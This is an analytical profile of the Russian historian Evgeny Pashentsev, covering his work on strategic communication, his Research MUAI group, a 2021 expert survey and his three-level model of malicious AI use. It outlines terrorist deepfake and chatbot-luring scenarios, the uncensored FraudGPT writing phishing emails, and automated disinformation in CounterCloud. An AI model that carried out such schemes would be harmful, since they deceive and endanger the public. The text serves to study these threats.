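# Evgeny Pashentsev: career and views on the malicious use of AI

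## From history to strategic communication

Evgeny Nikolaevich Pashentsev (Евгений Николаевич Пашенцев) is a Russian historian and specialist in political communication. He works at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry and directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (the Center), a Moscow association that holds conferences and publishes books. Since 2018 he has written at length about the malicious use of AI, by which he means intentional antisocial action, open or hidden, that uses AI. He is particularly concerned with how such action affects people's minds and, through them, politics.

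Pashentsev is a historian, and his views on AI merit attention because he had already studied how governments, armies and media try to change what a population believes. He treats AI as a new tool for doing this. In *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (2019), he and the political scientist Darya Bazarkina, a frequent co-author, argued that AI obliges scholars to rethink the existing studies of psychological warfare, but that ignoring that experience would be as dangerous as underrating what is new. If they are right, it matters how well his framework handled the older cases.

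### Degree and posts

His degree is Doctor of Sciences in general history, the Russian term for the history of the world outside Russia, which suits his later writing on Latin America. Russia has two research degrees where most countries have one. The lower, Candidate of Sciences, is internationally equivalent to a PhD, according to a note on HSE University's staff page for the historian Evgeny N. Trefilov. The Doctor of Sciences requires a second dissertation, sometimes decades later. *Istoriki Rossii* (Anikeev, Egorova and Rodionov 2004), a who's who of Russian scholars of foreign history, lists one medievalist with a candidate's dissertation from 1951 and a doctoral one from 1973.

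It is unclear where Pashentsev studied, when he took the degree and what his dissertations were about. His biographical notes omit these details, and *Istoriki Rossii* has no entry for him. The missing entry means little, since the book's compilers complain that they got almost no replies to their mailings to history faculties.

In early 2019, Pashentsev was a professor and leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy's Institute of Contemporary International Studies and a senior researcher at St Petersburg State University's School of International Relations, according to the affiliations in his article with Bazarkina. Modern Diplomacy's *Evgeny Pashentsev*, an undated author page that cannot be earlier than December 2022, adds a professorship in the philosophy of language and communication at Lomonosov Moscow State University.

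The latest dated record is the biographical note in Pashentsev (2024), in *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, a report that the Center issued in April of that year. The note lists him as still a leading researcher at the Academy and now also a professor on St Petersburg's master's programme in AI and international security. It omits the Moscow professorship, perhaps because he had left it or because the note is selective. It also mentions an honorary research fellowship at Birmingham University in October and November 2005, and seats on the boards of two journals, *Comunicar* and *The Journal of Political Marketing*. It is unclear which posts he held in 2025 and 2026.

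That note omits one relevant affiliation. ISTINA, Moscow State University's research database, lists him as a member since 2017 of the Network of Intellectuals, Artists and Social Movements in Defense of Humanity, which it places in Venezuela, so Pashentsev writes about Latin American politics as a participant as well as an observer.

### Three terms

Strategic communication is the coordinated use of words, images and actions by a state or organisation to reach long-term goals. Pashentsev usually describes it as the synchronisation of "deeds, words and images". Deeds rightly come first, because a government that announces friendship and then cuts trade sends a message it did not intend. His example of success is Russia's approach to Argentina. President Dmitry Medvedev visited Buenos Aires in April 2010 and announced that Russia had returned to South America. Russia's growing trade with the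 region and its state media's expansion into Spanish supported that claim.

Other writers define strategic communication differently. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *Strategic Communications* (2016) acknowledged at the outset that the term often lacks a clear definition. Missiroli (2016) preferred a definition from the London think tank Chatham House, which describes a series of "sustained and coherent activities" that help an organisation to understand its audiences. Pashentsev's definition also makes the policy itself part of the message.

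Psychological warfare is the planned use of information and other means to change what an opponent thinks, feels or does. In earlier work Pashentsev preferred the phrase "information war", which he defined in nearly the same way, as purposeful influence, open or hidden, that states, parties or companies use to damage or acquire each other's non-material assets for material gain. He cites the American media campaign against France in 2003, after France opposed the invasion of Iraq, to show that even allies do this to each other. Restaurants renamed French fries "freedom fries", and television networks showed angry Americans pouring away French wine.

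The example does not quite fit the definition, which requires planning. Pashentsev writes that the United States launched the campaign, but the evidence in his footnote concerns restaurants and broadcasters. Officials may have encouraged them, or people may simply have been annoyed with the French. The footnote contains no evidence of a plan.

Perception management is a campaign to shape how a chosen audience sees a person, event or country. Pashentsev uses the term for strategic communication without the accompanying actions. He argues that if the European Union answers its critics with better stories about itself without changing its policies, it will end up practising perception management, whether or not anyone intends it.

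### The Center and its books

The Center began in March 2002 as an association of researchers and consultants from different countries. By its own account in the 2024 report, it has organised hundreds of conferences, round tables and workshops on security and strategic communication, and published more than 30 books as well as reports, with over 109 authors from 29 countries. It also runs GlobalStratCom, a platform meant to hold five international research associations. Two were under way in 2024, one linking Russia with Europe and the other linking it with Latin America.

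According to the same report, Pashentsev has written or edited 40 books and written more than 250 academic articles. Both figures come from a body he directs, in a report he edited, and the book count includes collections of other people's chapters.

The Center's list of its books gives no authors and dates only the last entry, a pair of reports from 2021 and 2022. The first title is from 2002, so the list is probably in rough chronological order. The early entries include *Armies and Politics*, *Russia and Latin America* and several volumes on India. Then come training courses in public relations, a study of mass media and PR in Bulgaria, and several books on "communication management", Pashentsev's broad term for using every form of communication, from advertising and journalism to propaganda, as a tool of management. Further down, the language becomes more confrontational. *The Presidents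 in Media Focus*, a study of psychological warfare in Latin America, is followed by *Hugo Chavez and Psychological Warfare in Venezuela* and a book that calls Ukraine a "strategic provocation". Next is a volume on EU-Russia relations, and most of the titles after it concern AI.

How many of these are his? Three can be tied to him with some confidence:

- *Armies and Politics*, a 412-page collection. Pashentsev (2002), in *Armies and Politics*, shared the editing with V. Miniar-Belorouctchev.
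- *Communication Management and Strategic Communication* (2012), which Pashentsev cites as his own. The Center's list has two books under that main title, and the citation does not settle which one he meant.
- *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations* (2018), where Pashentsev, Bazarkina and colleagues (2018) brought together eleven contributors, among them the former Italian foreign minister Franco Frattini. Pashentsev and Erik Vlaeminck were the editors.

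Bazarkina and Pashentsev also cite a 2014 work by Pashentsev and Polunina among studies of psychological warfare and perception management. This could refer to *The Presidents in Media Focus*, but the short citation gives no title. The list does not make clear who wrote the two books on Hugo Chávez, the Venezuelan president. Nor is it a careful document, since it describes *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations* (2018) as a Russian-language book, while St Petersburg University's catalogue gives the original language as English.

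### Russia's return to Latin America

In his 2012 article *The Strategic Communication of Russia in Latin America and its interpretation in the USA*, Pashentsev argues that Russia wrecked its own reputation in Latin America in the 1990s. Its trade with Cuba shrank thirtyfold between 1990 and 1993. Russian officials went to Chile to discuss "transitional periods" with Augusto Pinochet. By the end of the decade, Russia's leading economic partners in the region were the Bahamas and the Virgin Islands, which sheltered the proceeds of privatisation. He thinks hostile Western coverage made things worse, but that Moscow's actions at home and abroad did most of the damage.

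Under Vladimir Putin and Medvedev, Russia's actions in Latin America improved, and its image there then began to improve too. Trade with the region rose from about $6 billion to $18 billion in the second half of the 2000s, and Moscow dealt with left-wing and conservative governments alike. Russia's communication with the region also grew to match. The news agency RIA Novosti opened a bureau in Cuba in 2008, supplements from a Russian government newspaper appeared in large Latin American dailies, and the state channel RT started broadcasting in Spanish. The Russkiy Mir Foundation, created by presidential decree in 2007 to promote the Russian language abroad, opened centres in Peru and Brazil.

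This half of the article is better than its patriotic tone suggests, because Pashentsev holds Russia to his own standard. He writes that Russia needs "real progress, not its propagandistic imitation." He complains that the state agency for cultural cooperation has a website only in Russian, that Russian organisations make poor use of social networks, and that nobody in Russia has seriously measured whether these efforts work. He also reports a 2008 Gallup poll in which Latin Americans were more likely to disapprove than approve of Russia's leadership, and a median of 62% had no opinion.

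He is less careful about the United States. Gallup found that Colombians and Venezuelans tended to approve of Russia's leaders, and Pashentsev asks why Colombians did, given that no Russian leader had visited their country. He considers it obvious that they had seen too much of the Americans, whose military presence in Colombia was about to grow. But the poll results he discusses don't cover Colombians' motives, and the timing of the military increase is weak evidence of them.

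Pashentsev's account of Washington's intentions has much the same problem. In March 2011 the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, told a Senate committee that America was in an information war and losing it. Pashentsev treats this as an official declaration of information war on most of the rest of the world. That reading is exaggerated, since Clinton was speaking about rival television networks at an appropriations hearing, and Pashentsev himself suggests that the aim may have been to get money from the budget. His figures for RT's lead over CNN International on YouTube come from RT. He reasonably objects that American politicians were describing ordinary competition for trade and audiences in the language of enemies, which can lead to bad decisions, but his own reading of Clinton's testimony is open to the same objection.

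### The quarrel with Brussels

By 2018 Pashentsev was applying the argument to Europe, where relations had collapsed after the crisis in Ukraine. He wrote *Strategic Communication under Rising International Tension* (Pashentsev, 2018) for a Minsk workshop of the PfP Consortium, a network of defence academies and security institutes that grew out of NATO's Partnership for Peace.

Pashentsev argues that the EU has practically no strategic communication, despite employing many people to communicate. Officials speak of unity, he says, but citizens believe what they see, which is a gap between north and south, rising debt, quarrels over migration and growing inequality. He gives several reasons for the failure: Brussels treats strategic communication as a tool for press officers when it should be a function of strategic decision-making, the people responsible for it rank too low, and the EU lacks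 a successful strategy to communicate. He sees behind these problems a small elite, the "De Lux of the EU", that benefits from the present arrangement and has little reason to change it.

In 2015 the EU set up the East StratCom Task Force, a team of eleven, to answer Russian disinformation. Pashentsev objects that a unit with this purpose reduces strategic communication to rebuttal. At this point in his argument, he does not examine whether the disinformation existed. He also cites accusations that Russia interfered in European elections as examples of a tendency to blame Russia, without examining whether they are true.

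He also attacks the EU Institute for Security Studies over its 2016 report, complaining that it put Russia and the Islamic State "in one basket" and never mentioned the EU's shortcomings in its 53 pages. The second complaint is false, because the passage he has just quoted from the report blames the EU's loss of influence partly on "internal divisions, inadequate policy delivery, and mounting populism". A narrower objection is fair and follows directly from his insistence on deeds, which is that the remedies he quotes are about presentation, such as more storytelling and more "real people".

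The chapter then turns to what he calls strategic psychological warfare, the concept that matters most for his later writing. Psychological warfare has tactical, operational and strategic levels, and the strategic level aims to redirect the development of a whole country or of the international system. One side does lasting damage to the other's intangible assets to win in the material sphere. Typically, Pashentsev writes, an outside power looks for a regime that is already decaying through corruption, bureaucracy and inequality. It works to deepen discontent inside the country and isolation outside it, and when the decay is plain to everyone, it moves openly through local proxies. He distinguishes the result, "regime change", from genuine revolution, which he thinks nobody can manufacture or abolish. If the outside power pushes at the very end of the decay, the outcome is chaos or a real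 revolutionary force that nobody controls. He cites Libya after the NATO intervention as an example of such chaos.

He says that Russia and the EU increasingly wage this kind of warfare against each other, and that this endangers both. He also notes that Russia has proposed a resolution at the United Nations every year since 1998 that opposes, among other things, the mass manipulation of another state's population. According to him, Western governments were willing to discuss cybersecurity but not the management of perceptions.

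Pashentsev says that strategic psychological warfare works by aggravating existing problems, that a campaign may run for years, and that the target is very often unaware of its character and scope. He does not address how to distinguish such a target from a country with the same corruption and unrest but no hidden campaign. The two might look exactly the same. Telling them apart requires documents, money trails or defectors, and his general scheme is no substitute for that evidence.

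Pashentsev continued to work on these subjects after he took up AI. St Petersburg University's publication list for 2020 includes a new chapter by him on Russia's strategic communication in Latin America and a Palgrave Macmillan edition of the EU-Russia book. In his introduction to that edition, he concluded that the two sides should not infringe on each other's basic interests. In a review of *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations, Tensions, Challenges and Opportunities*, Kvarantan Soldatić (2021) found the book clear and comprehensive. She thought that the non-Russian contributors helped its objectivity, but added that they did not belong to the academic and think-tank elite whose work has the widest reach. She also noted that the contributors gave the Russian political establishment's unwillingness to change its policy as one of the main reasons for the deadlock, which a reader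 of Pashentsev's own chapters might not expect.

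## The turn to AI and the research he organised

In November 2018 Pashentsev spoke about AI at a Russian Foreign Ministry round table on freedom of expression online and international information security. He later wrote in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this speech was the first to systematically raise the question of how malicious use of AI affects international psychological security. He uses this term to mean protecting the system of international relations from negative psychological influence, including deliberate destabilisation.

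The claim is too broad, because Miles Brundage and colleagues had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* nine months earlier, in February 2018. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop and had authors from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They divided the dangers into digital, physical and political ones. The political part covered targeted propaganda and faked video, which are also Pashentsev's subjects. Two of the threats that Bazarkina and Pashentsev listed in their 2019 article came from the report: the use of commercial drones or driverless vehicles as weapons, and attacks by autonomous machines far from whoever launched them.

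Pashentsev has a stronger claim to have introduced the concept of international psychological security than to have identified the problem of malicious AI use. He and Bazarkina searched earlier studies for a definition of the concept, found none and wrote their own. Brundage and colleagues treated politics as a separate domain, while Pashentsev considers the psychological effect of any attack, so the hijacking of a city's transport system matters for the panic it causes as well as the casualties. This emphasis comes directly from his earlier work on psychological warfare.

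### Two papers from 2019

*Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security*, the published extracts from Pashentsev's speech, opens with the unprecedented speed at which AI was advancing. His article with Bazarkina opens with nearly the same sentence. Its hypothesis is that malicious AI use raises threats to psychological security to "a qualitatively new level". Two scenarios about terrorists take up most of its second half.

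In one scenario, a terrorist group uses a program to search social media for people who match criteria such as age, income and political views. A chatbot posing as someone with the same opinions invites each of them to a fake political event, where the group kidnaps or kills them. After a wave of such killings in several countries, the group claims responsibility in the name of allied governments, perhaps with deepfakes (AI-made video or audio of real people). The group hopes that leaders with little time to think will respond with force.

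The other scenario is based on EMBERS, an American government programme launched in 2012 that forecast unrest, epidemics and election results from about five million messages a day. Terrorists who obtained such a system could time a massacre of worshippers to coincide with a predicted protest. Bots would then publish posts blaming the government, or fake messages in which the government claimed responsibility.

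Bazarkina and Pashentsev conclude that their study confirms the hypothesis, but it can't, because an imagined attack shows at most that something is possible. Their evidence that terrorists were already using AI is thin. They mention drones, which need not contain any AI, and the study of victims' weaknesses, and they concede that the Islamic State's technical training materials were mainly about encryption.

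Their remedies are more concrete than their evidence. They propose that security services check whether a public event and its organisers are real, and that anyone with an invitation be able to look up the event's virtual certificate. This might well defeat the chatbot. It would also give the state a register of political meetings, a risk they do not discuss even though they insist on democratic rights.

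The other paper, from a European conference on fuzzy logic, proposed a tool. Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, wanted software to help decision-makers counter destructive psychological influence on individuals, society and the state. Pashentsev was one of the four authors. Their design combined three methods:

- Fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects in which each arrow has a strength. A user changes one factor, such as trust in the police, and calculates how the others move.
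- The method of hierarchies, which breaks a decision into criteria and ranks the options by comparing them in pairs.
- Neural networks, which would learn from data gathered on the internet.

The authors meant this as a defence, but the same model could be used to find messages that inflame a population as well as ones that calm it. The opponents they named were terrorists, criminals and the strategists of "colour revolutions", the usual Russian term for mass protests that Moscow regards as organised from abroad. Pashentsev's account of strategic psychological warfare gave no way to tell a foreign operation from domestic unrest. A cognitive map will not provide one either, because the people who draw its arrows must first decide what caused the protest.

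### Research MUAI and its projects

Pashentsev coordinates Research MUAI, an international group that dates from 2019. MUAI stands for "malicious use of artificial intelligence". By his account, the group led to cooperation among researchers from seven countries, and by late 2021 its members had published more than 40 articles in indexed journals.

The group is small and has good access to Russian officials. Members from Russia, Romania and France took part in its panel at St Petersburg State University in November 2020, and about 40 people attended, according to *Challenges for international psychological security with use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Latin American news agency ALAI. At a UNESCO conference in the Siberian region of Ugra, the regional governor opened the panel on malicious AI use, according to ALAI's *Academic events in Russia*.

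The Russian Foundation for Basic Research (a state fund) and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences funded a study of malicious AI use in Northeast Asia from 2021 to 2023. Pashentsev's Russian team included Bazarkina, a lecturer at HSE University, two doctoral students from St Petersburg and a master's student. One of the doctoral students, Ekaterina Mikhalevich, later wrote with him about China. He may recruit more students through his teaching on the St Petersburg master's programme.

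As part of the project, Pashentsev assessed how far AI had already changed psychological warfare. In November 2021, he listed eight advantages that AI might give to psychological operations and thought that only two existed in practice: the volume of information and the speed of producing and spreading it. He called this assessment "rather approximate". He returned to the list in *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank. By then the list had nine entries, and he counted six as achieved based on the project, adding data processing, prediction, decision support and new ways to educate people. He still considered the credibility and emotional force of AI-made content to be future advantages.

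He does not say how to tell when an advantage has been achieved, and the verdict on credibility was out of date when he repeated it. The article introduces the Center's April 2024 report on the BRICS countries, which describes a fraud in Hong Kong three months earlier. A finance worker was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but his doubts went away after a video call in which every colleague he saw was a deepfake, and he paid out $25 million.

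The group's most visible publication is *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), which Pashentsev edited. It has 23 contributors from 11 countries in Asia, Europe and North America. An international academic publisher released it, whereas the Center publishes its own reports. The chapters cover deepfakes, the manipulation of news agendas, software that detects emotion, and the use of AI in election campaigns, terrorism and attacks on companies' reputations. Pashentsev calls it the first book in its area, but as with the round table, that claim depends on defining the area by his own term.

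A narrower group, ten researchers from three countries, wrote the April 2024 report. It covers ten countries of BRICS, the association that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had just enlarged. The Center published it in English, Chinese and Russian. Pashentsev wrote the introduction and the conclusion, and wrote or co-wrote eight of the ten country chapters. He and Bazarkina wrote the chapters on Brazil, India and South Africa without a local co-author.

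The chapter on China did have one, Nelson Wong of a Shanghai research centre. Its main finding is that China mostly faces attempts to discredit its AI industry, together with deepfakes, chatbots and AI-written news sites. In one of its examples, police detained a man in Gansu province in 2023 after he used ChatGPT to invent a train crash with nine deaths. The story appeared on 21 accounts and drew 15,000 views. Attacks on infrastructure, according to the chapter, had not yet led to major incidents.

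The Gansu and Hong Kong cases are well chosen and show that the harm is real, but both are crimes committed for money. The authors add that scattered misuse by individuals and small firms can hide large psychological campaigns by states, but they give no example of this.

In the Russia chapter, Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe voice-cloning fraud and a fake address by Putin, announcing martial law in three regions, that some Russian stations broadcast in June 2023. They also classify Google's 2017 decision to rank the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik lower in search results as a malicious use of AI, at the gravest of Pashentsev's three levels of threat. That classification requires that the decision's main purpose was psychological damage. The chapter does not show this, though one can object to the decision as unfair or political. It also does not examine any use of AI by the Russian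 state against people abroad.

The report leaves out how governments are responding. *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues, 2024), a journal article from the same year, discusses the Chinese response. It is unclear what Pashentsev has published or organised since then.

### The 2021 expert survey

The Northeast Asia project also included an expert survey, the closest Pashentsev's work comes to measurement. He had already gathered expert opinions in a June 2020 collection, *Experts on the malicious use of artificial intelligence* (Pashentsev, 2020). For the survey, he sent 13 questions to 58 specialists in 14 countries between June and October 2021. He looked mainly for people in political science, international security and law who had already shown an interest in the subject.

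Nineteen people from ten countries answered the questionnaire. More than half were from the two countries that funded the project, seven from Russia and three from Vietnam. Two were from the United Kingdom, and one each came from Belarus, Belgium, Cuba, France, Poland, Romania and the United States. All but one had a PhD, and at least nine had peer-reviewed publications on malicious AI use and psychological security, but only four were technical specialists in AI. Pashentsev discarded two further questionnaires because he could not tell who had sent them.

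Nine questions were open-ended, with a combined limit of about 800 words for the answers. The other four asked how much malicious AI use raises the threat to international psychological security, worldwide and in Northeast Asia, now and by 2030.

| Threat to international psychological security | Strongly | Noticeably | Only slightly | Not at all | No choice made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
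| World, by 2030 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Northeast Asia, 2021 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Northeast Asia, by 2030 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The experts expected things to get worse. All four who chose "only slightly" for the world in 2021 chose something stronger for 2030. The questionnaire does not define "strongly" or "noticeably", so it is hard to say how much worse they expected things to get, and nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether the ten were right. Pashentsev also replaces "noticeably" with "significant" in his commentary and with "substantial" in his short summary of the survey, both of which are stronger than the word the experts chose.

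"Strongly" has a majority of only one, and that depends on the counting method. The British respondents, Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, filled in one questionnaire together, and Pashentsev counted it as two experts. Counted by questionnaire, the split for 2030 is either ten to eight or nine to nine. Bakir and McStay also account for two of the four missing choices on Northeast Asia in 2030. They wrote that they did not know, and that the answer would depend on how governments reacted to trials of emotion-reading technology.

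Pashentsev chose Northeast Asia because it combines advanced AI with bitter disputes between states, which ought to make it more dangerous than the world at large. But only two experts on the panel chose "strongly" for the region in 2021, against five for the world, and the gap remained in their forecasts. Pashentsev does not comment on this difference. The panel was not well placed to judge, since none of its members came from China, Japan or either Korea (he planned a separate survey there), though at least a third had published on the region.

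When Pashentsev asked which countries in the region faced the highest threat, six experts put China first, and Japan and South Korea got one first place each. The experts gave different kinds of reasons, so the ranking combines countries suspected of causing the threat with likely victims. Bakir and McStay named China because it develops and exports surveillance technology. Vitali Romanovski named South Korea and Japan because highly connected societies are easier to attack. Alexander Raikov named all three as the most dangerous economic competitors of the United States.

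Seven experts thought the public in the region knew too little about the threat, while four were more positive. The experts were split about evenly on whether governments were ready, and they disagreed about how much international cooperation could achieve.

### What the panel can and cannot show

An invited panel is a reasonable way to collect concerns in a young field, and the open answers are more useful than the counts. Robert Borkowski feared the invisible manipulation of mass moods. Bakir and McStay worried about systems that read emotions from faces, voices and bodies, and Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann worried about the use of AI to impose a world with a single dominant power. Matthew Crosston did not accept Pashentsev's wording of the opening question. The totals also don't reflect Bakir and McStay's point that nobody had proved that online manipulation had changed the result of an election,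 and that perhaps nobody ever would.

This variety also weakens the counts. Two experts who both ticked "strongly" may have had quite different dangers in mind.

Pashentsev acknowledges that the survey's experts came from too few regions, that the circle of specialists was still forming, and that there were too few questions for a comprehensive analysis. He warns that the word limit may have cut short the experts' reasoning, and that they differed in competence and in how much time they had. Few of them discussed using AI itself as a defence, which he attributes to the shortage of technical specialists. Above all, he says, researchers should combine such surveys with other methods.

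He describes a reply rate of 33% as high but does not mention the effect of choosing whom to invite. He drew up the list himself, largely from people who already studied the subject, and such people are more likely than their colleagues to think it important. A survey that Bazarkina and Pashentsev had cited two years earlier did not handpick its participants. Katja Grace and colleagues approached all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, a lower rate of 21%.

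Pashentsev already knew and had worked with 21 of the 58 people he invited. This biased the sample less than one might expect, because one-third of them (seven) replied, the same share as among the strangers.

His conclusions go well beyond the experts' answers. He reports that none of them blamed malicious use on AI as such, and then calls the public's major concerns about AI "completely unfounded". But he had asked only about malicious use, so the experts had little occasion to discuss accidents, unemployment or systems that escape control. He also writes that "we are closer than ever to the end of human history", and warns of a techno-fascism in which a narrow elite disposes of a population it no longer needs. None of his four closed questions bears on these views.

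The Center published a second survey in December 2022, with 25 experts from 12 countries. In his article about it for RIAC, Pashentsev writes that the two surveys can be used to trace continuity and change in expert opinion, but he gives no answer counts. Instead, he discusses world events since the first survey, including fears of recession, the use of AI on the battlefield, and the war in Ukraine, which he blames on NATO's advance. He also discusses Yoon Suk-yeol, who campaigned for the South Korean presidency with a deepfake avatar of himself. Pashentsev says the avatar helped Yoon win, citing press reports about its popularity.

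These events may be good reasons to worry more, but they do not show whether the experts became more worried. Even a change in the totals would be hard to interpret, because the second panel was larger and drew on more countries. The clearest evidence of a change of mind would come from people who answered both times.

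## His account of the threat and its remedies

In his surveys, Pashentsev asked experts how serious the threat was. He explained his own view of the threat in his commentary on the first survey, in late 2021, and again in the introduction and conclusion to the 2024 report on the BRICS countries. His main idea is that whoever controls how a population sees the world hardly needs to attack it in any other way, and that AI brings such control closer.

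### What he wants to protect

Pashentsev defines malicious use of AI as intentional, which excludes accidents and honest mistakes. He calls those responsible "antisocial actors". In 2021 his list included individual criminals, organised crime, terrorists, neo-fascists, financial and commercial firms, the media and "corrupt elements in government". By 2024 he had changed the last item to corrupt state institutions. He treats it as fairly obvious who acts against society's interests, although people disagree about what those interests are.

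Pashentsev builds his idea of psychological security on earlier work. In a 2023 paper on AI and personal data in Russia, he and Blekanov cite Russian studies from the 1990s by Roshchin and Sosnin and by Grachev, then turn to the American psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow thought that once people have met their basic physical needs, they want security, including protection, stability, good health and confidence about the future. For psychological security at the national level, Pashentsev borrows the Russian scholar Barishpolets's 2013 definition, the protection of citizens, groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences.

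He added the international level himself, and it concerns relations between states. He fears destabilisation by states, other organisations or supranational bodies seeking competitive advantage, and says it may be partial or complete, local or global, brief or lasting, hidden or open. Since a system of states has no mind to protect, the definition makes sense only if it refers to the people inside the system. In his 2019 scenario, for example, terrorists fake a government's admission of guilt, which could start a war if another government believed it.

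Neither definition mentions truth, so an accurate exposé that destroys trust in a government could count as a negative psychological influence, while a comforting lie might not. The Russian edition of the BRICS report uses the broader term "информационно-психологическая безопасность" ("information-psychological security"), but adding "information" to the name does not solve this problem.

Pashentsev argues for a single framework more convincingly than he defines his terms. He says most researchers study deepfakes, bots and predictive software separately, and so miss what happens when someone uses them together.

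### Three levels of threat

The lowest of his three levels is distorting AI's image, which can be done without using AI. Horror stories about robots taking everyone's job can slow down useful technology and cause political conflict. Inflated promises can mislead investors and governments, and may end in a market collapse. Pashentsev himself expects unemployment to worsen sharply as AI becomes cheaper, so it must be the intention behind a scare story that makes it malicious.

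The second level covers harmful acts whose psychological effects are a by-product, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the misuse of drones and commercial AI systems. One of his examples is FraudGPT, a chatbot that criminals could rent in 2023 for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. It had no safeguards against criminal questions, and when researchers asked it for a phishing email, it also suggested where to put the malicious link. Its developer advertised more than 3,000 sales.

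At the third level, psychological damage is the main purpose. In May 2023 several verified Twitter accounts shared a fake image, apparently AI-made, of an explosion near the Pentagon, and the stock market briefly dipped. Pashentsev puts deepfakes on the border between the second and third levels when they deceive particular people for a short time, as in the Hong Kong fraud, and at the third level when someone uses them to shape a mass audience's reactions.

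Another of his third-level examples is a genuine video of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, which people mistook for a deepfake on 1 January 2019. Pashentsev says this led to a failed military coup. The case illustrates how deepfakes can damage trust in real footage, but it does not fit his definition, because nobody had used AI to cause the damage.

The levels can also combine. He classes a terrorist drone attack on civilians as a second-level threat, even though it causes panic and shock. The attack reaches the third level if the terrorists support it with a broad information campaign, partly run with AI, to manage how the public understands the attack, whom it blames and how long it stays afraid.

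This distinction is useful because the two versions call for different defences. Air defence might stop the drone but would not affect the campaign. However, the case does not quite follow from his definitions, which sort threats by their main purpose. Terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten everyone else, so by that test the drone attack would be a third-level threat from the start. In practice he seems to use two tests, one for what the attackers want and one for whether they run a campaign.

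### Why he ranks psychological control highest

Pashentsev ranks the third level highest because it might one day allow antisocial groups to control public consciousness. He argues that anyone with reliable psychological control of an enemy would need the other two levels only as support. He does not rank the levels by the number of deaths, and he accepts that threats at the two lower levels could be catastrophic and could even lead to a third world war.

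Pashentsev's account of the threat draws on an argument about dictatorship. In 2021 he wrote that people under an open dictatorship know they are oppressed, and some will look for an alternative despite the risk of prison or death. He thinks a hidden dictatorship is more dangerous because it surrounds people with half-truths until they have no real choice, and they do not notice the loss. A society that has lost its ability to see clearly may not even try to respond to an attack.

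The argument is sound only if the influence is "reliable". Propaganda that sways some people some of the time would not make cyberattacks or weapons secondary. His classification cannot settle whether AI can do much more than that, because the question requires evidence.

His most developed example of possible future developments is the avatar of Yoon Suk-yeol used in South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign. It looked nearly identical to Yoon, but swore and joked in a way that appealed to younger voters. The director of the avatar team said that it expressed Yoon's usual words better than Yoon did. Seven million people visited a website where they could question it, and it sometimes used humour to deflect attention from Yoon's past scandals.

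The campaign presented the avatar openly, so it was not a forgery. Pashentsev worries that an avatar can give a politician qualities the real person lacks, and that voters may absorb the improved version even when they know it is artificial. An avatar also needs no rest and can adapt to its audience, so real people will find it increasingly hard to compete. He asks whether "deepfake presidents" will soon replace televised ones.

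Speechwriters and make-up artists have long made candidates sound and look better too, but they could not hold a separate conversation with every voter. Yoon's campaign still does not fit well in a level that Pashentsev reserves for AI "designed primarily to cause psychological damage", because the team was trying to win votes. He says only that the campaign may have shown an early form of a dangerous method.

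### What AI adds to psychological operations

Propaganda is much older than AI, so Pashentsev needs to explain what AI changes. His two lists of AI's advantages for psychological operations, both offensive and defensive, compare as follows.

| Possible advantage | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of information | Achieved | Achieved |
| Speed of producing and spreading it | Achieved | Achieved |
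| Believability | In development | Not yet achieved |
| Strength of intellectual and emotional impact | In development | Not yet achieved |
| Data analysis | In development | Achieved |
| Prediction | In development | Achieved |
| Methods of persuasion | In development | Not on the list |
| Integration into decision-making | In development | Achieved |
| New ways to educate people | Not on the list | Achieved |
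| Higher-level thinking through general AI, strong AI and human–machine hybrids | Not on the list | May need scientific breakthroughs |

Nearly all the advantages he counted as achieved in 2024 help someone plan and run an operation. So by his account, the level of threat he ranks highest still lacked the two advantages it most needs, believability and impact, which determine whether an operation works on its audience.

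Pashentsev also cites CounterCloud, an experimental system whose creator used widely available tools to automate the production of disinformation for less than $400 a month, and reported that its output was convincing 90% of the time. This is good evidence about cost and volume. But the creator never released the system on the internet, so this example also lacks evidence of how many readers would have changed their minds.

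He also draws an analogy with an experiment in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a drug-design model search for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. It found 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Pashentsev suspects that someone could reverse other systems in the same way to find the best methods of harming public consciousness. The chemists, however, could already score toxicity. Nobody has an equally good score for psychological harm, although clicks and shares might be a crude substitute.

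### A sick society and "techno-fascism"

Pashentsev blames social conditions for most of this, rather than technical progress. In a column about the first survey, he wrote that the worst case would come from a deepening social crisis and stronger antisocial actors, while AI itself opened up great opportunities. In their 2024 article on China, he and his colleagues similarly wrote that economic problems, decaying institutions and polarisation favour malicious use.

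The mechanism resembles that of his strategic psychological warfare, in which an attacker exploits a country's existing decay. Manipulation unsettles people, which makes society less stable, and that instability unsettles them further. Pashentsev compares this to parasites devouring a social organism that was already sick. He says there is no conspiracy or central plan, because the parasites also fight each other, and the eventual catastrophe will reach even those who profit for a while.

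As evidence of the sickness, he notes that the fortunes of the world's billionaires grew from $8 trillion to $13 trillion in 2020, while the number of hungry people rose from 690 million in 2019 to 811 million. These are signs of a serious social problem, but they do not show that manipulation works better where inequality is greater. Researchers could test that by comparing countries.

His main historical example is Hitler's victory in the 1933 Reichstag elections, which he attributes to corporate-funded manipulation of the public. He also says that fascism relied on open violence and on banning alternative sources of information, so propaganda cannot have been the whole explanation.

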